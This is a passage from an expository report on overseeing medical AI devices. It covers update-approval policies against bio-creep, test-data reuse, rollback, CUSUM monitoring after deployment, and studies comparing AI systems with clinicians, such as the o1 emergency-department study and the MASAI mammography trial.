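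The simplest policies were to approve everything ("Blind") or nothing ("Fixed"). "Baseline" compared each candidate with the original version, and "Reset" compared it with the latest approved version. Neither limited the number of mistakes over a long series of tests.

The researchers designed two further policies that did. Both required a candidate to be acceptable against every version approved so far, starting with the oldest. Both also had an error budget. Each new candidate used up part of it, which the policy recovered once the test was far enough in the past. Under BAC ("bad approval count"), the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 time points stayed below 0.2. BABR, the more flexible policy, earned extra budget whenever a version proved clearly better than an earlier benchmark, so a company with a record of real improvements could get new versions approved faster.

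In one simulation, the researchers tried to produce bio-creep. Each candidate was 2.5 points worse than the approved version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the manufacturer alternated which measure got worse. In another, candidates improved for 15 time points and then switched between getting worse and getting better every ten time points. The table shows the sensitivity of the version in use at the end, averaged over 50 runs. Specificity was almost the same.

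| Policy | Candidate compared with | Gradual decline | Alternating decline and improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | Nothing | Not reported | 71.1% |
| Baseline | Original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Reset | Latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| BAC | Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | Every approved version | 77.7% | 79.9% |

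Under Reset, the classifier lost about seven points of both sensitivity and specificity in the first simulation, after an average of about nine updates that had each passed the test. Baseline prevented this but did badly in the second simulation, because the original version was so weak there that almost any later version could beat it, including versions much worse than the one already in use. The final figures partly reflect when in the cycle the simulation stopped. Averaged over the whole run, sensitivity was 77% under Baseline and 79% under BAC.

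A fixed comparison therefore limits how far performance can fall below the original but doesn't protect later gains. If the classifier improves from 90% to 95%, a manufacturer that must stay within one point of the original can let it fall back to 89%. This example supports the FDA's recommendation to compare each new version with both the original and the latest. Comparing it with every approved version would be stricter, because under the FDA's approach a classifier could rise to 95% and then slip back to 89% a point at a time.

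Stricter policies also delay improvements. When the simulated manufacturer simply retrained on more and more data, every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of 95% or 96%. But average sensitivity over the whole period was 92% under Blind and about 83% under BAC, where good versions waited longer for approval. Under Fixed, sensitivity stayed at 57%. A regulator who considers only bad approvals would overlook the harm to patients diagnosed by an old version during the wait.

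Feng and colleagues mostly assumed that patients and data sources stay the same. When they let the ranking of versions change over time, BAC approved candidates that looked better only at particular moments. Average sensitivity fell to 69%, compared with 71% for the untouched original. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem with approval rules intended to limit errors even when patients or data shift. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that BAC and BABR cannot limit errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. For a regulator who wants both, they suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between.

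American law partly protects against bio-creep from one product to the next. If a manufacturer chooses a device with a change control plan as the predicate for a new device, it must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under that plan. But once the FDA clears a later submission that includes the changes, the changed version can also serve as a predicate. The standard for comparison can then drop slightly with each round of filings.

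### Reusing the test data

A manufacturer may want to test every update on the same images because confirmed diagnoses are expensive, but the results become less trustworthy with each reuse. Suppose it tests twenty versions on the same 500 patients with the disease, and all twenty have a true sensitivity of 90% and independent errors. By chance alone, the best of them will score about 92.5% on average. If the manufacturer releases that version and reports the score, it claims an improvement of about 2.5 points that patients will not get.

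This can happen even if the developers never see the images and learn only the score after each attempt. They can keep the changes that raise the score and drop those that lower it, and the model gradually adapts to the peculiarities of those 500 patients. The FDA asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data how they will stop developers from learning too much about it. Feng and colleagues mention methods from machine learning competitions, which restrict what participants learn from repeated submissions. These methods cannot evaluate an update that needs a new kind of input, such as a blood test that nobody recorded for the original test patients.

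Testing each update on fresh cases is safer than reusing old ones, and Feng and colleagues' guarantees depend on it. A manufacturer could keep its old test set for development and reserve a sealed set of cases from recent patients for the final decision. It should also run the old version on the new cases, because easier cases could otherwise make the new version look better than it is.

An auditor should ask how many times the manufacturer tested the update, as well as the final score. The FDA's guidance permits retesting after a failure if the manufacturer finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. That is reasonable when a corrupt file caused the failure, but a company that retests often enough will eventually pass by luck.

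### Cases the old version got right

In the earlier example, an update raised correct results from 900 to 920 out of 1,000 but also introduced new errors, so the full comparison needs four numbers.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 |

The 40 patients in the top right are new errors, equal to 4.4% of the cases the old version got right. The decision depends only on the 100 patients whose result changed between right and wrong. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would happen by chance about 6% of the time, so the evidence for any improvement is weaker than the rise in accuracy from 90% to 92% suggests.

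The kind of error matters too. If the 60 corrections are mostly skin folds that the old version wrongly flagged, and ten of the 40 new errors are missed large pneumothoraces (collapsed lungs), the update is probably harmful. A radiologist can review 40 cases by hand. The manufacturer could also set a separate limit in its modification protocol, such as allowing no newly missed large pneumothorax in the test set.

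Running past patients' data through the new version can identify patients the old version misdiagnosed. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they will do this, and whether they will tell patients and users if a result changes in a way that matters clinically. Suppose a hospital reruns 10,000 past X-rays and the new version flags 200 that the old one cleared. Some of those patients may need a call, while others recovered long ago or never had the disease. The hospital should decide before the rerun who will review the list, because leaving it unread would be hard to defend.

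### Staged release and rollback

Even a careful test can miss a failure that appears only in certain hospitals. In a staged release, the manufacturer gives the new version to a few sites before the rest. Suppose thirty hospitals each take 600 chest X-rays a month, and the new version makes a new, serious error in one patient in 500. In the first month, the error will affect about 36 patients if all thirty hospitals install the version together, but about four if only three install it. With three hospitals, there is still a 97% chance of at least one case for staff to find.

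The first sites to receive an update may not recognise a fault in it. They are more likely to notice one if the old version runs silently on the same patients and someone reviews each case where the two versions disagree. The first sites should also differ in their scanners and patients, because three similar university hospitals could all miss a fault that affects only portable scanners in small emergency departments.

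Rollback means restoring an earlier version after a problem appears. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they will have criteria or a plan for rollback. The criteria should exist before release, because a company that has just announced an improvement has a reason to explain away the first bad results. For the classifier, one missed large pneumothorax might trigger a review, and three in a month might trigger a rollback.

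The hospital can roll back only if it still has a working copy of the old version, with its threshold and database. If the product depends on another company's model, rolling back may be impossible once that company retires the model. Rolling back also restores the old version's errors, and that version may suit current patients less well if the hospital has since replaced its scanners. Sometimes it is safer to switch the software off and let radiologists read the X-rays in the usual order.

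Restoring the old version does not help patients whom the faulty one has already misdiagnosed. The hospital can find these patients and ask a radiologist to reread their scans if its logs record which version produced each result.

The FDA also asks whether users may refuse an update. A hospital with a good reason to wait might benefit from that choice, but the manufacturer then has to support and monitor several versions at once.

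### Systems without separate versions

All of these checks require a finished version to test, which a continuously learning system may never produce. If a classifier at one hospital adjusts its parameters after each of 600 X-rays a month, it goes through 7,200 versions a year. By the earlier estimate, measuring sensitivity to within five points at 1% prevalence takes about 13,800 patients, or 23 months at this hospital. The result would be an average over 13,800 versions, of which only the last would still be in use.

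If software installs updates automatically, a regulator would have to approve the learning process and set limits on it. In its guidance, the FDA says it will consider plans for such updates, but notes that they are more complex. It suggests that manufacturers limit the range of automatic changes. A manufacturer might, for instance, let the software recalibrate its probabilities but not change how it recognises disease.

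It could also have software test each new set of parameters on a sealed group of cases and reject any that do badly. But with thousands of tests a year on the same cases, the system would probably adapt to them, and its scores would soon mean little.

A more practical design lets one copy learn in the background while a locked copy serves patients. Every few months, the manufacturer freezes the learning copy, tests it and releases it if it passes. These periodic updates are slower than continuous learning, which might adjust a system to a new scanner within days. But a continuously learning system might also learn from a week of mislabelled images just as quickly, before anyone had checked the result. Since a classifier's patients and scanners usually change over months, the delay seems reasonable.

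Current practice is close to this. *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing adaptive medical AI, reports that marketed devices are generally locked after authorisation and that even changes within an authorised plan need controlled validation.

### Whether learning from patients is research

Some bioethicists argue that diagnosing patients with a system that learns from them is medical research, because it uses their care to improve a product, and that hospitals should treat those patients as research subjects. The Belmont Report, a founding document of American research ethics, distinguishes clinical practice, which aims only at the good of the individual patient, from research, which aims at "generalizable knowledge". A woman whose X-ray goes through an adaptive classifier benefits from its output, but she would benefit just as much if it learned nothing from her. The learning benefits later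 patients and the manufacturer. And if training the original model on patients' data was research, it is hard to see why further training should stop being research once the product is on sale.

The classification matters because it changes who has to look after the patient's interests. A doctor is supposed to put the patient first, whereas a manufacturer wants data, particularly from people with rare conditions, and may therefore encourage hospitals to use the system on patients who don't need it. Staff may also order an extra scan to confirm a diagnosis for the training set, which exposes the patient to radiation and perhaps to worrying findings that turn out to be harmless. Research rules would require an ethics board to review such decisions.

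One reply is that the risk is negligible if every change stays within limits that a regulator has approved. But regulators require those limits because the system can learn something false, and the limits keep that risk small without removing it. Supporters of the research view add that a patient may reasonably object to serving someone else's project without being asked, even if it does her no harm.

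Supporters of "learning healthcare systems", in which hospitals routinely use the care they give to learn how to improve it, argue instead that the line between practice and research has become a poor guide to what needs oversight. Hospitals already study their infection rates and change their procedures without asking each patient, and supporters say that requiring consent for every improvement would leave hospitals using worse methods. This argument is persuasive for low-risk learning from ordinary records, but less so when a company profits from the data or when patients undergo extra tests.

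Most people on the research side also accept an exception. An implant that learns to predict one patient's seizures serves that patient, so its learning is part of her treatment. If the manufacturer also uses the results to improve other people's implants, the exception no longer applies.

The argument applies to periodic updates as well as continuous learning, because a manufacturer that collects hospital records for a periodic update also uses patients' data to benefit others. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers whether their data collection complies with the rules that protect human subjects, however they install the update. Classifying the activity as research would not always require asking each patient for consent, because American rules let an ethics board waive consent for some studies that carry minimal risk and could not practicably go ahead without a waiver.

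The case for some independent ethical review is therefore stronger than the case for individual consent to every use of a record. A hospital that does ask for consent can let patients decline to contribute their data and still have the software read their scans. But if many people from one group decline, the system may become less accurate for that group.

Requiring permission to use patients' data does not protect them from untested changes in a model that learns continuously. A patient who keeps her scan out of the training set may still be diagnosed using parameters that changed that morning. With periodic updates, the manufacturer can at least test the new version before it affects her care.

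## Monitoring accuracy after deployment

A version that passes every test before release can still lose accuracy when disease definitions, scanners or patients change. Hospitals want to notice this quickly, but the only direct evidence of accuracy is patients' true diagnoses, which become available later than other monitoring data.

### What a hospital can watch, and how soon

| Evidence | When it arrives | Example for the pneumothorax classifier | Main weakness |
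|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | At once | Brightness of images, scanner model, patients' ages | Many changes are harmless |
| Outputs | At once | Share of X-rays flagged | May barely move when sensitivity falls |
| Clinicians' overrides | Within days | Flags that radiologists reject | Clinicians make mistakes too |
| True diagnoses | After months or years | CT results, later admissions | Late and incomplete |

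A CT scan may confirm one pneumothorax within hours, but a hospital may need months to collect enough confirmed cases to detect a change in the software's accuracy. An early cancer that the software missed may go undiagnosed for years.

The simplest check is whether the software is running at all. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms that it built and runs more than 10,000 times a week. Weekly runs of two of them fell to zero. In one case, someone had changed the description attached to a type of MRI series, so the software no longer recognised the images it was supposed to process. In the other, a change in the clinic's technical systems had cut off the model's images, and the team retired it because an alternative already existed. Before the clinic expanded its monitoring in 2024, it often learned of such failures from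 radiologists who were waiting for results.

Monitoring inputs takes more judgement. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, simulated monitoring two commercial chest X-ray products at two British National Health Service trusts. The team includes staff of Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform. At one trust, the platform flagged 78 of 898 images as unusual, mostly because of poor positioning, implants or other problems with the image. But the researchers set the threshold just above the 90th percentile, so the platform would flag almost a tenth of the images even if nothing had changed. A hospital using this method should look for a rise in the flagged share.

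Clinicians may reject an alert that is correct, or ignore one that is correct but useless, so overrides can be a misleading measure of a model's accuracy. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a standard format for recording each use of a medical AI system, and reports tests at four sites. At one of them, a hospital in Ho Chi Minh City, a model used data from a wearable pulse sensor to warn that a patient's tetanus was getting worse. In one patient, clinicians dismissed or doubted five alerts that came less than six hours before the disease reached its most severe grade. Across all 15 patients, staff ignored alerts more often when the disease was already severe, perhaps because they could see the deterioration for themselves.

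Growing agreement is just as hard to interpret. Luis and colleagues asked four readers at each of two trusts to accept or reject the software's findings in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed level at one trust but rose at the other, from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the last, as estimated by the fitted model. The rise could reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should lead one to reject it. The readers may also have learned that the software was usually right. The researchers couldn't tell these explanations apart because they didn't have the true diagnoses.

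### Why inputs and accuracy can change separately

Suppose the hospital buys a scanner that produces brighter X-rays. A monitor that tracks brightness raises an alarm on the first day, but the classifier may be as accurate as before if the preprocessing code evens out the brightness. Concept drift, such as a new definition of the disease, can lower accuracy even when the images look the same.

The loss may not show in the outputs either. Suppose the hospital takes 500 chest X-rays a month, five of which show a pneumothorax. With 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the classifier flags an average of 54 a month, of which 4.5 are true cases and 49.5 are false alarms. If sensitivity falls to 80%, the average falls to 53.5. The monthly count typically varies by about seven in either direction by chance, so nobody would notice a drop of half a flag.

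### The cumulative sum chart

Sensitivity therefore has to be measured from confirmed cases. If the hospital calculated it each month from five cases, one miss would change the result by 20 percentage points. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart instead carries evidence forward from one case to the next. The chart belongs to statistical process control, a group of methods from manufacturing. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes how these methods use statistical limits to separate a normal range from a breach.

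The hospital first chooses an acceptable miss rate, p₀, and an unacceptable one, p₁. Here they are 10% and 20%, which correspond to sensitivities of 90% and 80%. After each confirmed case, the chart's value is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + wₜ), starting from S₀ = 0,

where wₜ = ln(p₁/p₀) if the classifier missed the case and wₜ = ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)] if it caught the case. A miss adds ln 2, or 0.69, because it is twice as likely at the unacceptable rate. A caught case subtracts 0.12. The value can't fall below zero, since otherwise a long run of good results would build up a credit that delayed a later alarm. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit, h, which is 2.5 in this example.

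| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| S | 0 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 1.15 | 1.84 | 1.73 | 1.61 | 2.30 | 2.99 |

The tenth case takes the value past the limit of 2.5. With this limit, a classifier that still has 90% sensitivity causes a false alarm about once every 330 cases, or every five and a half years at five cases a month. If sensitivity falls to 80%, the alarm comes after about 41 cases on average, or eight months. A higher limit would produce fewer false alarms but take longer to detect a drop in sensitivity.

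Luis and colleagues applied CUSUM charts to the product's outputs, which can be monitored without knowing the diagnosis. For each finding, such as a mass between the lungs, they estimated the probability p that the product would report it, given the patient's age and sex. They then tested whether the odds of a report had doubled or halved. In the chart for doubling, a reported finding adds ln[2/(1 + p)] and an absent one adds ln[1/(1 + p)], which is negative. A report therefore adds more when it was less likely. It adds 0.60 if p was 10%, but only 0.29 if p was 50%.

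The researchers set each limit by simulating 5,000 stable runs, so that a chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm. Three findings crossed a limit for one product and one for the other. Some of these signals may be due to chance, because the researchers did not correct for the number of charts, and forty such charts would give two false alarms on average. A signal may also mean that more patients have the disease, not that the product has changed.

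### How long detection takes

A hospital could also wait for a fixed number of cases and then run one test. To distinguish a sensitivity of s₀ from a lower one, s₁, with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power, it needs about

n = [(1.645 × √(s₀(1 − s₀)) + 0.84 × √(s₁(1 − s₁))) / (s₀ − s₁)]²

confirmed cases. For a fall from 90% to 80%, this is [(1.645 × 0.3 + 0.84 × 0.4) / 0.1]², or 69. At five cases a month, collecting them takes 14 months, during which the classifier would miss about 14 patients instead of seven. If each diagnosis takes six months to confirm, the hospital learns of the problem after 20 months.

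The CUSUM chart's average of eight months is shorter partly because the chart gives more false alarms. A hospital that repeated the 69-case test indefinitely would get a false alarm about once every 20 tests, or every 23 years.

Pooling cases across hospitals shortens the wait considerably if all of them have the same fault.

| Hospitals | Confirmed cases a month | Time to collect 69 cases |
|---|---|---|
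| 1 | 5 | 14 months |
| 5 | 25 | 3 months |
| 10 | 50 | 6 weeks |
| 30 | 150 | 2 weeks |

The platform that Luis and colleagues tested shares only aggregate results, so patient records stay inside each trust.

Pooling cases across hospitals can hide a fault at one of them. If sensitivity falls to 80% at one of ten hospitals and stays at 90% at the others, the pooled figure falls only to 89%. Detecting that one-point drop takes about 5,700 cases, or nine and a half years at 50 cases a month. The affected hospital would detect its own ten-point drop much sooner, after 69 of its own cases. Keeping a separate chart for each hospital avoids this but produces more false alarms. If ten hospitals each run a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. A pooled chart is therefore better suited to faults that affect every hospital, such as a bad update, and local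 charts to problems at one hospital, such as a new scanner or a change in its patients.

Averages also hide errors in small groups within a hospital. At Mount Sinai in New York, Noori and colleagues monitored a model that predicts missed appointments. It predicted too many overall but too few in the evening, when it predicted that 32% of patients would miss their appointments and 59% did. Evening appointments made up 0.07% of the 2.9 million predictions, so the error had almost no effect on the total.

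### Tests that need fewer diagnoses

Confirmed diagnoses are scarce, so a hospital must use them carefully. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing occasional manual checks with a sequence of statistical tests with known error rates. It treats a change in the data and a loss of performance as separate questions.

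The hospital compares a sample of patients from before deployment with a recent sample to test whether both could have come from the same population. It can test inputs such as images and ages without diagnoses, but it needs diagnoses to test whether the relation between inputs and disease has changed.

If either test finds a change, the hospital tests the model's performance. The hypotheses are

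H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ and H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ,

where M₀ and M₁ are the earlier and recent values of a measure such as sensitivity, and τ is the largest drop the hospital will accept. The hospital can instead test whether recent performance is below a fixed minimum. Allowing a margin requires many more cases. If the hospital will accept any sensitivity above 85%, detecting a fall to 80% takes about 340 confirmed cases instead of 69, or more than five years at five a month.

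Dolin and colleagues also suggest labelling each prediction as right or wrong and testing whether the pattern of errors across patients has changed. Suppose the classifier used to make 50 errors in standing patients and 50 in patients lying down, and now makes 10 and 90. If the mix of patients is the same, overall accuracy hasn't changed, but this test can detect the shift in errors from standing patients to those lying down.

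To reduce the number of diagnoses it needs, the hospital can choose which patients to investigate, such as those with the least certain predictions. Dolin and colleagues cite methods that choose cases this way while controlling the test's error rate. But the chosen cases are probably harder than average, so the hospital can't simply calculate sensitivity from them. It can also use a substitute for the diagnosis, such as a billing code, a laboratory result or an earlier outcome. These substitutes contain errors, and their relation to the disease can change.

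A hospital that follows the proposed sequence, waiting for an alarm about inputs before collecting diagnoses, will miss any loss of accuracy that leaves the inputs unchanged. It needs a small, steady supply of confirmed cases even when nothing seems wrong. Dolin and colleagues list gradual drift and finding affected subgroups as open problems, and don't cover language models.

One way to check a language model is to ask it the same question several times and compare the answers. In San Diego, Noori and colleagues logged a model that reads patients' records to report on the quality of sepsis care. Its repeated answers agreed 95% of the time on average, but only 86% when it had to identify an infection. A sudden fall in agreement could reveal that a supplier had changed the model. High agreement does not show that the answers are correct, since a model can repeat a mistake.

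### Finding disease in patients whom the system cleared

All these calculations assume that the hospital knows about the missed cases. But a cleared patient may never return, or may go to another hospital, and the first hospital then has no record of the miss.

This problem is worst when software issues normal reports without a radiologist. Hospitals ordinarily look for errors by comparing two radiologists' readings, which they cannot do when no radiologist has read the X-ray. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the software classifies as normal. As with any reference standard, they should do so without seeing the software's output.

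Radiologists will find very few misses if they reread a purely random selection of cleared X-rays. In the hospital with 500 X-rays a month, the classifier clears about 446 patients a month and misses a pneumothorax once every two months on average. If they reread 100 of the cleared X-rays each month, radiologists will find a missed case about once every nine months.

The hospital can find more misses by rereading a larger share of the X-rays that scored just below the threshold. Suppose about 50 of the cleared X-rays each month score between 0.3 and 0.5 and about 400 score below 0.3. Radiologists reread all 50 in the higher group and a random 50 of the 400, so the workload stays at 100. When the hospital estimates total misses, each miss found in the lower group counts as eight because radiologists reread only one in eight of those X-rays.

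Suppose that after a year the classifier has caught 47 cases, and the rereading has found five misses in the higher group and one in the lower. The estimated total is 5 + 8 = 13 misses, so sensitivity is 47 out of 60, or 78%. If the radiologists had not happened to see the one miss in the lower group, the estimate would have been 47 out of 52, or 90%, so the uncertainty is large. Omitting the lower group would be worse, because the hospital would never find the cases that the classifier missed with confidence. The hospital can also search for cleared patients who had a CT scan or were admitted with a collapsed lung soon afterwards.

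### Faults that monitoring found and missed

It is unclear how many manufacturers plan to monitor their products. Dolin and colleagues write that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after deployment, but the review they cite counted only prospective surveillance studies included in public FDA summaries. It found such studies, meant to follow the device after it went on sale, in the summaries of 62 of 692 devices authorised up to 2023. A manufacturer could have a plan that isn't in its public summary. The figure also predates draft guidance from 2025 in which, according to *From Bench to Bedside*, the FDA says manufacturers should have a plan for monitoring performance.

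*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of devices cleared up to July 2023 had reports of adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 devices authorised through November 2024, of which 60 had been involved in recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. These low percentages offer hospitals little reassurance, because faults that nobody looks for don't lead to recalls.

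For almost four months, Noori and colleagues monitored BEACON at a hospital in Bern, where the model warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care. Its circulatory warnings depend partly on lactate, a substance in the blood that rises when tissues lack oxygen. Among patients who would develop circulatory failure within eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate test was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor could easily have mistaken the falling score for a sign of recovery, when nobody had tested the patient's lactate for almost a day.

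BEACON's developers had looked for this effect before deployment and found only a minor one. Their test had excluded times when lactate or blood pressure measurements were missing, which is when the problem occurs. Monitoring revealed the fault because it included every prediction the model made in use.

The Bern team also kept a CUSUM chart of the difference in AUC between men and women. For circulatory failure, the chart briefly crossed its limit and then fell back. Each 18-day period averaged only about ten women, and the researchers concluded that the small numbers probably caused the spike. Restricting the model's use immediately would have been a mistake.

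Mayo Clinic's monitoring recorded a fault long before anyone understood its cause. During 2024, an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck on CT scans failed to produce a result increasingly often, although the overall failure rate stayed below 5%. When it failed, specialists had to draw the outlines themselves, which raised the median time per scan from 19 to 44 minutes. They reported failures one at a time, and each seemed different. Only the annual review showed that most came from new scanners whose images were larger or divided into thinner slices than the algorithm could handle. Comparing failure rates between scanner models each month would probably have revealed the cause earlier.

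Luis and colleagues lost part of their evidence because the platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, and nobody had extracted the data from the second trust by then. They could therefore report on inputs and outputs at only one of the two trusts.

### What to do after an alarm

When an alarm shows that something may have changed, someone has to find out what. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* says many institutions use AI without a sustainable way to monitor it. It recommends assigning responsibility for monitoring and setting "stop rules", much like the switch-off conditions in an audit plan.

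Staff investigating a drop in accuracy should first check for routine causes. Images may have stopped arriving, someone may have changed the threshold, or the hospital may have started confirming diagnoses differently. If none of these is the cause, staff can run the missed cases through the previous version. If that version catches most of them, the latest update is the likely cause. If it also misses them, the patients or images have probably changed.

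Meanwhile, the hospital may need to restrict the system's use. Mayo Clinic stopped sending large or thinly sliced images to its artery algorithm while it developed a new model. In Bern, the hospital stopped notifying doctors of alarms that BEACON raised within an hour of admission. These made up 16.5% of its alarms, came when doctors were already at the bedside, and were about as frequent in patients who stayed stable as in those who later deteriorated. If staff can't identify the affected patients before the software runs, a hospital should run it without showing its results until the cause is clear.

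Recalibration helps when the model still ranks patients correctly but its scores have become too high or too low. For example, if a new scanner lowers every pneumothorax score by 0.1, lowering the threshold by the same amount restores the old sensitivity. Recalibration wouldn't have corrected BEACON's fault, because a low score could mean either a healthy patient or an old blood test. It also creates a new version of the model, so the hospital has to test that version and restart the CUSUM chart from zero.

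Rolling back a model makes sense when the fault began with an update, but does little when the cause is a new scanner. Kadoury and colleagues describe how PACS-AI automatically returns a model to silent testing if it breaches limits on fairness or calibration, then restores the earlier version if the problem persists.

Finally, the hospital should report the fault to the manufacturer and the regulator, and tell patients whose diagnoses may have been wrong. Other hospitals may use the same version but have too few cases to notice the problem. A useful report identifies the version and the affected patients, and states the number of cases examined and how staff confirmed the diagnoses. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the FDA's public database of adverse events for AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. It found that much of the information was missing,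 and that what remained was often inaccurate, vague or misleading.

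## Finding out whether the system or the clinician is more accurate

Monitoring can show a hospital that a system has become less accurate, but not whether it is more accurate than the hospital's clinicians. Anyone settling a disagreement between the two would want to know this. Many studies have compared systems with clinicians, but the headlines usually leave out details needed to interpret the results.

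### What a claim of superiority has to specify

Anyone who claims that a system beats doctors should specify the task, the patients, the information each side had, the reference standard and the doctors it was compared with. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's language model o1 with two experienced physicians on 79 patients from a Boston emergency department. The model and the physicians each listed likely diagnoses at three stages of each visit. Two other physicians scored the lists and could rarely tell which came from the model. The table shows how often a list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

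| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| First assessment by a doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

*Science* published the study in April 2026. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports headline accuracy figures of 67% for the model and 55% for physicians. The gap was widest at triage. At admission, the model was ahead of the first physician by only three patients (63 to 60).

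Smithsonian Magazine notes that the physicians and the model both worked from written records alone. This put the physicians at a disadvantage, because they would normally also examine and question the patient, while the model had everything it would normally have. The records were also written by staff who had seen the patient and chosen what to note down. The result therefore supports using the model for a second opinion on a patient's file, but it doesn't show that the model would do better than a doctor at the bedside.

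The choice of task also matters, because emergency decisions, as Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge, often concern how urgent a case is, where to send the patient and what to do immediately, more than the exact diagnosis. A doctor who can't tell pneumonia from a blood clot in the lung may still be right to keep the patient in hospital. In a separate experiment with 18 teaching cases, the researchers measured the proportion of "cannot-miss" diagnoses that the model and the physicians listed at triage. The model's median was 92%, which was not significantly higher than the physicians' result.

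The choice of reference standard can favour either side. In breast screening, radiologists decide which women to recall for further tests, so a study that counts only the cancers found at screening gives the radiologists an advantage. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested Transpara, a commercial system, on 117,709 past mammograms from Norway. Version 1.7 had an AUC of 0.949 for cancers found at screening, but 0.908 when the researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a negative screening and the next scheduled one.

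Finally, "doctors" may mean the average doctor. Suppose ten radiologists have sensitivities from 74% to 94%, with an average of 84%, and a system with the same specificity as each of them reaches 88%. The system is more sensitive than the average radiologist but may be less sensitive than three of the ten, and a hospital that replaced one of those three with it would miss more cases. In Sweden and Norway, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, so outperforming a single reader may not be enough either. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) argues that outperforming the average physician does not by itself create a legal duty to defer to the system.

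### From written cases to randomised trials

The weakest common design uses vignettes, written descriptions of patients. They are cheap to produce, and hundreds of doctors can answer the same case, but the person writing the case has already decided which facts matter. A language model may also have seen published cases during training. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this with 143 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 79.8% of cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% of later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

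They also used six previously unpublished cases. The model's median score was 97%, against 74% for physicians with their usual reference tools, but with so few cases the difference was not statistically significant. The preprint nevertheless claims "superhuman" abilities in every experiment. The published paper has a more modest title, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, according to Medical Brief.

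A retrospective reader study is stronger because it uses real scans or records from patients whose diagnoses are now known. The comparison in the Boston emergency department is close to this design. But doctors may read differently when no patient depends on the answer. Researchers also often add cases of disease to save time, and a radiologist who expects cancer in half the images will probably flag more of them than one who expects it in 1 in 150.

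A silent trial can also compare the system with clinicians if researchers score the clinicians' own diagnoses of the same patients. This removes most of the artificial conditions, but the true diagnosis may remain unknown for patients whom only the system flags. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the ScreenTrustCAD study dealt with this by giving the system some influence. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result. If the AI score exceeded a set limit, the mammogram went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it. Cancers that only the system had noticed could then be confirmed, though cancers that both the radiologists and the system missed would still appear only later.

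The strongest design for deciding whether to use a system is a randomised trial that measures patient outcomes. It captures everything that follows from the system's output, including clinicians ignoring it. However, these trials usually compare clinicians who have the system with clinicians who don't. Without a group diagnosed by the system alone, they can't show whether the system or the clinician is more accurate.

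### The MASAI mammography trial

The largest such trial in breast screening is Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). Between April 2021 and December 2022, Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores.

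The main question was whether this would lead to more interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues answered it in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table also includes detection rates from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which Sánchez reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026).

| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
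|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

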